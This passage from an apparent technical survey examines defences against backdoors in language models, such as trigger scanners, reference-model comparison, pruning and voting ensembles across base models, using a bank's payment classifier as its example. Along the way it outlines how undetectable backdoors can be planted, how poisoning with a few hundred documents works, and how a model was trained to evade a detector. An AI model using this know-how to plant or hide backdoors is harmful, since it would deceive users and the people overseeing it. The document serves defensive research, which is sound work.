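Patronus can also clean a model by training it to treat a text the same way with or without the detected triggers. In one test on news classification, this lowered the attack success rate from 78% to about 4%. A model that never had a backdoor scored about 6% because of ordinary errors. Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. Their most successful attack variant worked 100% of the time on the news task before cleaning and about 4% of the time afterwards.

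For models that generate text, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that requires no guess about the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
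2. It picks out strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores them. A likely trigger makes the model pay little attention to the rest of the prompt, makes its output less varied, and leads it away from its usual answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

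The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In the missed cases, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner has a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all thirteen about 5% of the time.

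Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on backdoors that models had learned through supervised fine-tuning, mostly with fixed trigger phrases. They did not test backdoors from poisoned web pages in the pretraining corpus. The scanner might also work less well on a base model without any chat training, which may not have learned the marker used in the first step. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

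Triggers often work even when they are incomplete or slightly wrong, so a defender may find a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. However, an attacker could train the model to respond to fewer variations of the trigger.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a reference model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then measure how far apart the two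 models are on a new prompt x:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(hᵣ(x), hₛ(x))), summed over the layers,

where hᵣ and hₛ are the activations of the reference and the suspect, and cos is their cosine similarity. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the reference did not learn.

In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. More usefully, prompts similar to the trigger often scored high too. One backdoor responded to people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three above, although neither kind set off the backdoor. A defender who knew nothing about the trigger could have used these scores to work towards it.

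A person has to interpret the output, which is a ranking of 518 groups of prompts. About 26 groups would exceed the paper's 5% threshold even if nothing were wrong. The method is unlikely to lead a defender to a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a model to keep the comparison from detecting its backdoor. This made the Harry Potter backdoor much less reliable. It worked on 13% to 48% of triggered prompts across the training strengths they tried, down from 100%. They tested this on only one backdoor, and they warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence".

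The bank's main difficulty would be finding a clean reference. An earlier release from the same developer might have been trained on the same poisoned documents, in which case both models would respond to the trigger in the same way. Using the base model as the reference for checking a voter has the same problem. The comparison might reveal poison from the voter's shard, but a backdoor inherited from the base model would be in both models and could go unnoticed.

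It makes sense to use more than one scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues applied Bullwinkel and colleagues' method to one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

### Removing a backdoor

Some methods try to remove a backdoor by disabling the part of the network that carries it. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for words that make a model process harmful requests as if they were harmless, then disable the neurons most involved in that processing. They report that disabling 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success rates by more than 95% in relative terms across six open models, while keeping 97% of normal performance on average.

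If a backdoor worked every time, a relative reduction of 95% would still leave it working up to 5% of the time. The search also starts from harmful requests, so it might miss a backdoor that makes a model approve payments, because the text of a payment doesn't have to look harmful.

Cleaning changes the base weights, so the bank would have to fine-tune all the voters again from the cleaned model and compute new certificates. It should also repeat its tests on the new voters, in case fine-tuning brings the behaviour back.

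### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Scanning has mathematical limits, although a better scanner might catch more backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. They prove that the company could plant a backdoor the bank cannot detect, under assumptions that depend on what the bank can inspect.

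Suppose first that the bank can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The company can make the model check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the loan application, such as the last digits of the amount. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company has chosen. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient testing procedure will find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This works for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

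A bank that can read the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger proof, but it covers far fewer models, only certain networks with one hidden layer of random features. It shows that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices, are hard to solve.

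In this construction, the company uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. An audit of the corpus and training code would miss the tampering. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the company had drawn them honestly.

The second proof does not apply to any pretrained language model. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, and pretrained weights do not follow one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks, with backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with unlimited computing power. However, the first layer must be a frozen random matrix, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The paper also describes a 2024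 construction that covers some language models, but that construction relies on a form of program obfuscation that is far from practical.

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples seems much less able to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognise triggers from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can use the same training to recognise them too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this.

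The argument shows how a defender can work out the full rule from examples, but not how to find those examples, so a bank that has never seen a triggered payment cannot use it. Kaneko's result also does not cover attackers who change the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. A clean scan should therefore reassure the bank more about poisoned web pages than about a skilled and dishonest supplier.

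### Planting a marker and counting the voters

The bank can measure how its own fine-tuning affects a backdoor by planting a harmless one in a copy of the base model. It trains the copy to give a fixed response to an invented word, the marker. For the payment model, the response could be "approve", as long as the copy never handles real payments. For models that generate text, it could be a change of language, as in *LLM Forensics* (2026), where planted triggers made models continue English prompts in French or German.

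The bank first confirms that the marker works nearly every time in the copy, that the copy otherwise behaves normally, and that the original base model does not react to the marker. It then fine-tunes a full set of voters from the copy, using the same shards, random seeds, learning rate and LoRA settings as the real ensemble. Finally, it gives every voter a few hundred payments that should go to review, each with and without the marker. A voter counts as still reacting to the marker if adding it changes the answer to "approve" on more than, say, half of these payments. The bank should choose this threshold before looking at the results.

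With twenty voters and the earlier voting rule, three possible results would look like this, provided that every voter without the marker answers correctly.

| Voters that keep the marker | Vote on a marked payment | Plausible range for the survival share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | "review" wins 17 to 3 | 3% to 38% |
| 11 of 20 | "approve" wins 11 to 9 | 32% to 77% |
| 20 of 20 | "approve" wins 20 to 0 | 83% to 100% |

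The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the voters were independent. The voters share a training recipe, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the bank should repeat the test with several markers and random seeds.

If three voters keep the marker, the fine-tuning removes most simple backdoors of this kind, and the vote can tolerate the rest with a smaller margin. If eleven keep it, the bank should treat the result as a failure, because the next marker might survive in eight voters or in fourteen. If all twenty keep it, the ensemble offers no protection against even a simple backdoor in the base model, and adding voters trained the same way is unlikely to help.

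The bank should also record the vote on each payment. Twenty voters that each respond to the marker on 15% of payments would all fall below the threshold, but if they all responded on the same payments, the marker would decide the vote on each of those.

A low count does not rule out a backdoor built to persist, so a high count is more informative than a low one. Fine-tuning nearly removed Cui and colleagues' simple backdoor from Llama 3.2 1B but had almost no effect on their persistent one. A bank that had used the simple backdoor as its marker would have been badly misled. The bank can make the test stricter by using a marker designed to persist, but an attacker may know how to make a more persistent one.

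The data the bank uses to plant the marker also affects the result, because overlap with the fine-tuning data helps a backdoor survive. If the bank's data is private, planting the marker with public text is more realistic, while using the bank's own examples gives a more pessimistic estimate.

The test doubles the amount of fine-tuning, though a bank with 500 voters could avoid most of the extra work by testing only 50 randomly chosen shards. It measures how fine-tuning affects a known backdoor and gives no evidence about whether the real base model contains an unknown one.

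### Testing the real voters

A bank that has scanned its base model still needs to test the voters, because fine-tuning can activate a behaviour that the base model hardly showed. The planted-marker test would also miss such a behaviour, because its marker is active from the start. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Li, Liu and colleagues, found in its own experiments that defences designed for one phase, such as before or after fine-tuning, rarely worked against attacks from another.

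Testing only the voters isn't enough either. A backdoor that only a few voters keep may reduce the ensemble's margin without changing its answers. A scan of the base model might find it before the bank trains any voters. Zhao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations but not the trigger words, so it is worth trying any suspicious phrase from the scan on every voter and counting how many respond.

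Random prompts are a poor substitute for such targeted tests. If the bank runs a million ordinary payments through the ensemble and sees nothing odd, it can be about 95% confident that the backdoor affects fewer than three in a million such payments. That would be reassuring if the fault were accidental, but an attacker can deliberately include the trigger in a payment.

If an ordinary payment contains the trigger with probability q, the chance that n random payments include it at least once is

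1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a trigger phrase occurs in one payment in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A trigger made of three arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 125 trillion possibilities. Random testing becomes useful only if the backdoor also responds to many similar phrases. The bank would do better to concentrate on phrases from the scanners and variations on them.

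### Comparing the ensemble with the untuned base model

The bank can also compare the ensemble's answers with those of the untuned base model. If that model has no chat training and doesn't reply in the right format, the bank can instead check whether it gives a higher probability to "approve" or to "review".

Suppose the ensemble is unanimous on 800 payments, and the base model gives the same answer on 760 of them. Fine-tuning has clearly changed the answer on only 40. The ensemble members may agree on the other 760 because they share the base model, although many of these could be easy cases on which any competent models would agree.

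The payments most worth reviewing by hand are those where the base model and every ensemble member give the same wrong answer. Either a gap in the fine-tuning data or a backdoor could explain such an error.

For a more direct test, the bank can fine-tune a second ensemble after randomly shuffling the labels in each shard, so that they contain no information about which payments to approve. If the new voters still agree on "approve" for some payments and "review" for others, much of that pattern probably comes from the base model. If the agreement disappears, the result is less clear, because training on random labels may have destroyed knowledge that the original voters inherited from the base model.

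When the ensemble overturns the base model's answer by a wide vote margin, the bank should also check whether the fine-tuning examples support the new answer. If a dormant behaviour appears during fine-tuning, the voters will agree with one another and disagree with the base model, just as if they had learned the answer from their shards.

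## Reducing the dependence on one base model

Neither scans nor planted markers can prove that a base model is clean. A bank that wants stronger protection can change the ensemble so that one bad base model doesn't affect every voter. The most practical way is to start the voters from several base models, because the voting proof can then cover a limited number of compromised base models along with the poisoned examples. Researchers have also tried to extend certificates to cover pretraining, but so far their proofs either work only for tiny networks or depend on strong assumptions about the base model.

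### Counting compromised base models

Suppose the bank obtains B base models, fine-tunes m voters from each, and gives every voter its own shard. An attacker replaces the weights of q base models with anything at all, and also inserts or deletes k fine-tuning examples. Each compromised base model can change m votes and each example can change one, so at most k + qm votes change. As in the single-base theorem, each changed vote shrinks the winner's lead over a rival by at most two. The output therefore stays the same if the margin is at least

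2(k + qm) + 1,

where the extra vote rules out a tie.

With twenty voters on five base models, m is four. If the vote is 18 to 2 for "review", the margin is 16. One compromised base model and three poisoned examples can together change seven votes. A margin of 15 is enough to withstand that, so "review" is safe. A fourth poisoned example would raise the required margin to 17, which this vote doesn't meet.

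The ordinary certificate applies only to comparisons between ensembles that start from the same weights. The new bound also applies to comparisons between the bank's ensemble and the one it would have had if nobody had tampered with the base models, as long as at most q of them differ. Suppose a payment contains a phrase that triggers a backdoor in one base model. If the margin on that payment is large enough, five clean base models would have led to the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong for reasons other than the backdoor.

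The margin can't exceed the total number of voters, so the bound can cover only a minority of the base models. Two base models therefore give no protection. With two possible outputs, the winning output needs more than 83% of the votes to cover one bad base model out of three, more than 70% with five base models, and more than 60% with ten.

The bank could instead fine-tune every shard on every base model. With S shards it then has SB voters. A poisoned example reaches the B voters trained on its shard, and a compromised base model reaches S voters. Adding these up counts a voter twice if both its shard and its base model are bad, so the number of votes that can change is

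kB + qS − kq.

With 20 shards and five base models, there are 100 voters. If they split 90 to 10, the margin is 80. One compromised base model and four poisoned examples can change 20 + 20 − 4 = 36 votes, so guaranteeing the prediction against them requires a margin of 73. A fifth poisoned example would raise the requirement to 81, just above the available margin.

The table compares the designs for the bank's thousand examples. In every row the winner has 90% of the votes, and ties count against it.

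| Design | Fine-tuning runs | Examples per shard | Poisoned examples tolerated, all base models sound | Poisoned examples tolerated, one base model compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 shards, one base model | 20 | 50 | 7 | No guarantee |
| 20 shards, divided among five base models | 20 | 50 | 7 | 3 |
| 20 shards, each on all five base models | 100 | 50 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 shards, divided among five base models | 100 | 10 | 39 | 19 |

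Fine-tuning every base model on every shard takes five times as many runs as dividing the shards among the models, and it lets the bank's guarantee tolerate only one more poisoned example. Using the same hundred runs on a hundred smaller shards would strengthen the guarantee far more, provided that voters trained on ten examples each could still reach 90% agreement. They probably couldn't on a difficult task, so training every combination makes sense mainly when smaller shards would no longer be useful.

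Using several base models also makes a bad one easier to spot. The five voters trained on each shard differ only in their base model. If all 20 voters from one base model choose "approve" while the other 80 choose "review", the difference can't come from the shards, and the bank knows which base model to investigate.

By Hu and colleagues' figures, storing five base models the size of GPT-3 would take 1,750 gigabytes, instead of 350 for one. The bank also has to find suitable training settings for each model. If some base models are weaker than the rest, their voters will make more mistakes, which reduces the margin even without an attack.

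### Whether base models fail separately

The bound holds for any q, but the bank has to judge which q is realistic. If a single attack can compromise three of the five base models, a guarantee against one compromised model offers little protection.

Two models with different names may have a common ancestor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which makes sense because one was built on the other's language model. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of such questions, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. For the bound, a base model and everything derived from it count as one model.

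*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having language models vote on changes to computer infrastructure, warns that models from different families may also share pretraining sources. If several developers collect text from the same websites, the roughly 250 documents that can plant a backdoor in one base model may plant it in several, with little or no extra work for the attacker.

Developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs, which could spread a fault further. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained models on number sequences written by a model with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. The trained models picked up the preference, although the sequences never mentioned either animal. But the model that wrote the sequences had the same base as the models trained on them, so the result is only weak evidence about models from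 different developers.

None of these studies measured how often unrelated base models share a backdoor. The many measurements of ordinary shared errors are discouraging. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a bank that picked the most accurate base models would tend to get models with more similar errors.

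Most measurements from 2026 are of panels of models that judge other models' work or label text. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, compared 21 judge configurations and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Five judges from different families, with a correlation of 0.34, would be equivalent to about 2.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges from seven families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent ones. On one benchmark, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

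These studies disagree about how much changing the model family helps. *SynthAVE* found it considerably more useful than changing the prompt, and its panel beat every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that its ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, but reported that differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors in any simple way. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong, although that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

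Models that make the same mistakes on hard questions don't necessarily respond to the same trigger. Tampering with one company's weights leaves another company's unchanged, however similar the two models' ordinary errors are. Using several suppliers should therefore help more against a dishonest supplier or a replaced file than against poisoned web pages. Scanning helps more against poisoned web pages than against the other two threats, so the two methods complement each other.

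The bank can measure how often candidate base models give the same wrong answer on its own payments, using the method in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The method takes several answers from each of two models and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. It then divides the number of pairs that share a wrong answer by the number of pairs with at least one wrong answer.

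Suppose the right answer is "review", and out of five tries one model says "approve" three times and another says it twice. Pairing each try of one model with each try of the other gives 25 pairs. At least one answer is wrong in 19 of them, and both are wrong in six, so the measure is 6/19, or about 32%. Other things being equal, the bank should prefer base models that score low on this measure. It should also try any suspicious phrase that a scanner finds in one base model on all the others, because a low score on ordinary payments doesn't rule out a shared trigger.

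### Voting with different tokenizers

Base models from different developers usually have different tokenizers. One may have a single token for "approve" while another builds the word from "app" and "rove". This doesn't affect the payment decisions, because the bank can count each voter's finished answer as "approve" or "review". The ensemble can also vote on tool calls if a program first converts every call to a standard format.

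Longer text is harder. Ghitu and Wicker's voters choose one token at a time, so a simple count would treat "approve" and "app" as different votes even when both voters are writing the same word, which would shrink the margin without any attack. If "app" won, the voter that chose "approve" would have to continue from a fragment it rarely produces on its own. Combining the models' predictions one character at a time would give them common units, and Narang and colleagues cite a method that averages predictions this way. But a sentence has several times as many characters as tokens, so its certificate would have to hold for many more votes.

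Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid token-by-token voting by having the models score whole answers. Their guarantee also counts compromised models. The user has n models and assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It picks a model at random and takes an answer from it.
2. It asks all n models how probable that answer is.
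3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest scores divided by the average of all n scores.
4. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains.

For example, suppose the bank uses five models to write customer messages and assumes that three are safe. The other two have a backdoor and, on a triggered request, give a fraudulent message a probability of 90%. The three safe models give it 0.1%. Choosing one model at random would produce the message 36% of the time. Consensus sampling also draws the message in 36% of rounds, but it accepts 0.28% of those draws, so the probability of producing the message is 0.1% per round and at most 1% over ten rounds.

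In general, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and nobody has to define in advance which answers are unsafe. A backdoor can cause more risk than this bound allows only if it is in more than n − s models. If the models are the bank's voters, with m from each base model, then k poisoned examples and q bad base models compromise at most k + qm of them, so the guarantee covers that attack if n − s is at least k + qm.

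In principle, each model can score a text using its own tokenizer. But an exact score must sum over every way the model could split the text into tokens, and there may be a great many.

The larger problem is that safe models often phrase the same answer differently and so give each other's wording a low probability. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. When Narang and colleagues tried the method on two models that each began their answers with a different planted word, it abstained on all 64 requests. They attribute this to the strict assumption that only one of the two models was safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that sometimes returns one of the rejected answers closest to acceptance instead of abstaining, but the user still has to supply the number of safe models.

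### Splitting the pretraining data

The certificate can cover poisoned pretraining documents only if the pretraining data is split too. A developer could use a hash function to assign each document to one of five parts, then pretrain one base model on each part. The bank would fine-tune each model on a different shard of the fine-tuning data. Each pretraining document could then affect only one of the five models, so two poisoned documents could not change the majority if the vote was unanimous.

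Two is far fewer than the roughly 250 documents that known attacks need. The figure is so low because the proof assumes that one document can take over a whole base model. In the experiments, the number of documents needed hardly depended on the size of the corpus, so about 250 might also be enough for a part one fifth as large. An attacker who wanted three of the five votes and knew the hash function would then need about 750 documents. One who didn't know it would have to publish about 1,250 so that each part received roughly 250.

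Splitting would therefore make this kind of attack three to five times as much work, so it is more useful than it appears from the certificate. If someone proved that fewer than 250 documents can never take over a language model, the radius would be 749 instead of two, but nobody has. Mohgaonkar and colleagues made this kind of calculation for changed labels in idealised networks, a setting very different from language model pretraining.

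A split that covers both stages would also handle documents that appear in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. If the same hash function divides both datasets, the two copies go to the same voter. But if someone has reworded the fine-tuning copy, its hash will be different, and the copies may go to different voters. The document could then change two votes, so a unanimous vote of five would tolerate only one such document. Hashing the address of the original web page instead of the text would keep the copies together, as long as the developers had recorded the address.

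Training five models, each on a fifth of the data, takes about as much computation as training one model of the same size on all of it. But each of the five learns from much less text and will probably be weaker. The bank would also need a developer willing to pretrain models this way.

Skipping pretraining would be cheaper, but it would lose the kind of large accuracy gain that Liu and colleagues got from a pretrained encoder. A bank with 200 examples per shard couldn't train a useful language model from scratch.

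### Adding noise to the weights

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) directly addresses backdoors in downloaded base models. The method aims to make the fine-tuned model's answer on a text with a trigger match a clean model's answer on the same text without it. The certified radius is the share of a text's tokens that an attacker may change, so it is unrelated to the number of poisoned examples.

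The method adds random noise to both the model and its input. During fine-tuning, it adds a little noise to the last ten layers after every update. It then makes 20 copies of the finished model, each with different noise. For each input, it searches for the parts of the text where edits change the model's output most, since those parts may contain a trigger. It then edits those parts at random, and the 20 copies vote on the altered texts.

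The guarantee depends on the chance that the random edits destroy the trigger. Let ω be the probability of randomising each token in the suspicious part, t the length of the trigger in tokens, and p a cautious estimate of the share of votes for the winning answer. The answer is safe if

p − (1 − ωᵗ) > 0.5.

The term in brackets is the probability that part of the trigger survives. If all 20 copies agree, p is about 0.86 at 95% confidence. With ω = 0.9, part of a four-token trigger survives with probability 0.34. Subtracting this from p leaves 0.52, which just meets the condition, while a five-token trigger leaves 0.45, which does not.

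This doesn't cover every backdoor. The proof assumes that, on a text without a trigger, the noisy copies give the answer a clean model would give. That assumption fails if the base model always favours one company's payments, or if fine-tuning activates a dormant behaviour that needs no trigger. The calculation also assumes the search has found the trigger, because tokens elsewhere in the text have a lower chance of being randomised. A backdoor that responds to a topic may have no short trigger to find.

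The noise in the weights is less well justified than the rest of the method. Standard randomized smoothing would fine-tune a separate model on each of many noisy datasets. He et al. instead add noise to the weights and argue that this is approximately equivalent, but they assume part of that equivalence. All 20 copies come from one fine-tuned model, so they share its base model, as the voters in an ordinary ensemble do.

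In tests, the method lowered attack success rates more than TextGuard did, but many attacks still worked. One backdoor in the language model BERT succeeded 45% of the time on sentiment classification, compared with 53% under TextGuard. With the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, attacks succeeded between 24% and 27% of the time on three tasks.

For sentiment classification, the reported certified accuracy is 78.9% when an attacker may change a tenth of the tokens, but measured accuracy under the attack on BERT was 73.3%. If both figures are for the same model, either the triggers often changed more than a tenth of the text or some of the certificates were wrong.

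### Bounding every model that training could produce

Partition ensembles limit how many voters an attacker can reach. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) instead calculates how far an attacker could move the weights of a single model. It replaces each number in training with an interval that contains every value the number could take. If a weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next update could change it by −0.1 to 0.1, the new weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. After training, the method checks whether every model within the final intervals gives the right answer, including on slightly altered test inputs.

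*FullCert* covers small changes to all the training inputs at once, but not an inserted document with arbitrary content. Its intervals widen with every update, so the guarantee weakens as training goes on. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on two-dimensional points, with changes of at most 0.001 per feature, and on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with changes of at most 0.0001. Training from scratch, they could certify correct answers for 75% of the points and 60% of the digits, compared with 50% accuracy from guessing. Pretraining on 100 examples improved the results, but they assumed that nobody had altered those examples.

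In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to attackers who remove examples or replace a limited number of them with anything within a set range. At each update, their method calculates the largest effect the permitted changes could have on each weight. It usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. For handwritten digits with changed labels, it produced certificates in seconds, while the researchers put the time for 3,000 Deep Partition Aggregation voters at about 20 hours. But the voters gave stronger guarantees in every comparison.

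Computing time rises quickly as the calculations become more precise. For a model with just ten weights, trained on 128 examples of which one might have the wrong label, the interval method took 2.2 seconds. An exact method took 54 minutes and gave ranges for the final weights whose total width was about 22 times smaller.

The larger experiments by Sosnin and colleagues started from pretrained image networks and fine-tuned only the last layer or layers. In one, a network learned to recognise an additional eye disease, and half of each batch of 6,000 images showed that disease. Once 600 of those 3,000 images might be mislabelled, the certified accuracy was no better than the network's accuracy before fine-tuning.

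Like the voting proof, these proofs take the pretrained weights as given. In principle, the calculation could start with an interval around each base weight instead of a single value, which would cover small changes to the base model. But a supplier who plants a backdoor can change the weights by any amount, and the intervals already become too wide to be useful in networks far smaller than a language model.

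### Consensus that falls back on the base model

Narang and colleagues propose Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, a method without a certificate, for developers who buy fine-tuning data from several sources. Any source may have poisoned everything it supplies, so a limit on the number of poisoned examples would be of little use. The developer fine-tunes a separate teacher model on each source's data. The teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts, and the developer fine-tunes a student model, a fresh copy of the base model, on those answers. Only the student is used after training, which takes much less compute than running an ensemble.

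The teachers and the student all start from the same base model. The teachers write their answers one token at a time, and the developer can choose how to combine their predictions. The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to one. The base-relative rule compares each teacher's probability with the base model's. If all the teachers raised a token's probability, or all lowered it, the rule applies the smallest of their changes. If some raised it and others lowered it, the rule uses the base model's probability.

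This works well when the fault is in one source's data. In one experiment, three of four teachers had learned to give bad medical advice but the fourth had not, so the base-relative rule mostly kept the base model's behaviour. The student gave bad advice in at most 5% of its answers and still classified about 87% of users' requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model.

A fault in the base model has the opposite effect. Suppose a trigger in a payment makes the base model approve it with probability 0.95. After fine-tuning, two teachers have almost lost the backdoor and approve the payment with probabilities 0.10 and 0.20, but a third still approves it with probability 0.96.

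| How the teachers' predictions are combined | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|
| Average | 42% |
| Minimum rule | 71% |
| Base-relative rule | 95% |

Two teachers lowered the probability and one raised it slightly, so the base-relative rule restores the backdoor at full strength. An ordinary vote would have chosen "review" by two to one. Even if the third teacher had lowered the probability slightly, to 0.90, the rule would have applied only that small correction, not the two large ones.

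Narang and colleagues also describe a quorum rule, which requires support from only some of the teachers. A quorum of two uses the second-highest probability for each token, which lowers the probability of "approve" to 20% in the same example. But a quorum can let through faults that several teachers share. In the medical experiment, when three of the four teachers had learned to give bad advice, a quorum of three produced it in 36 of 80 answers.

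If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, it can't cause the teachers to give different answers. The student is then a copy of the base model fine-tuned on clean text, and the backdoor may survive as it would after any other fine-tuning. A fault without a trigger, such as a tendency to recommend one brand, is more likely to affect the new training answers directly. Narang and colleagues recommend the base-relative rule only when the base model is an acceptable fallback, and the base models in their experiments showed little of the unwanted behaviour.

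A bank could use voters from five base models to write the training answers instead, but the student would still have to start from one of those models. The ensemble's certificates would not apply to the student, because they cover votes and the student answers on its own.
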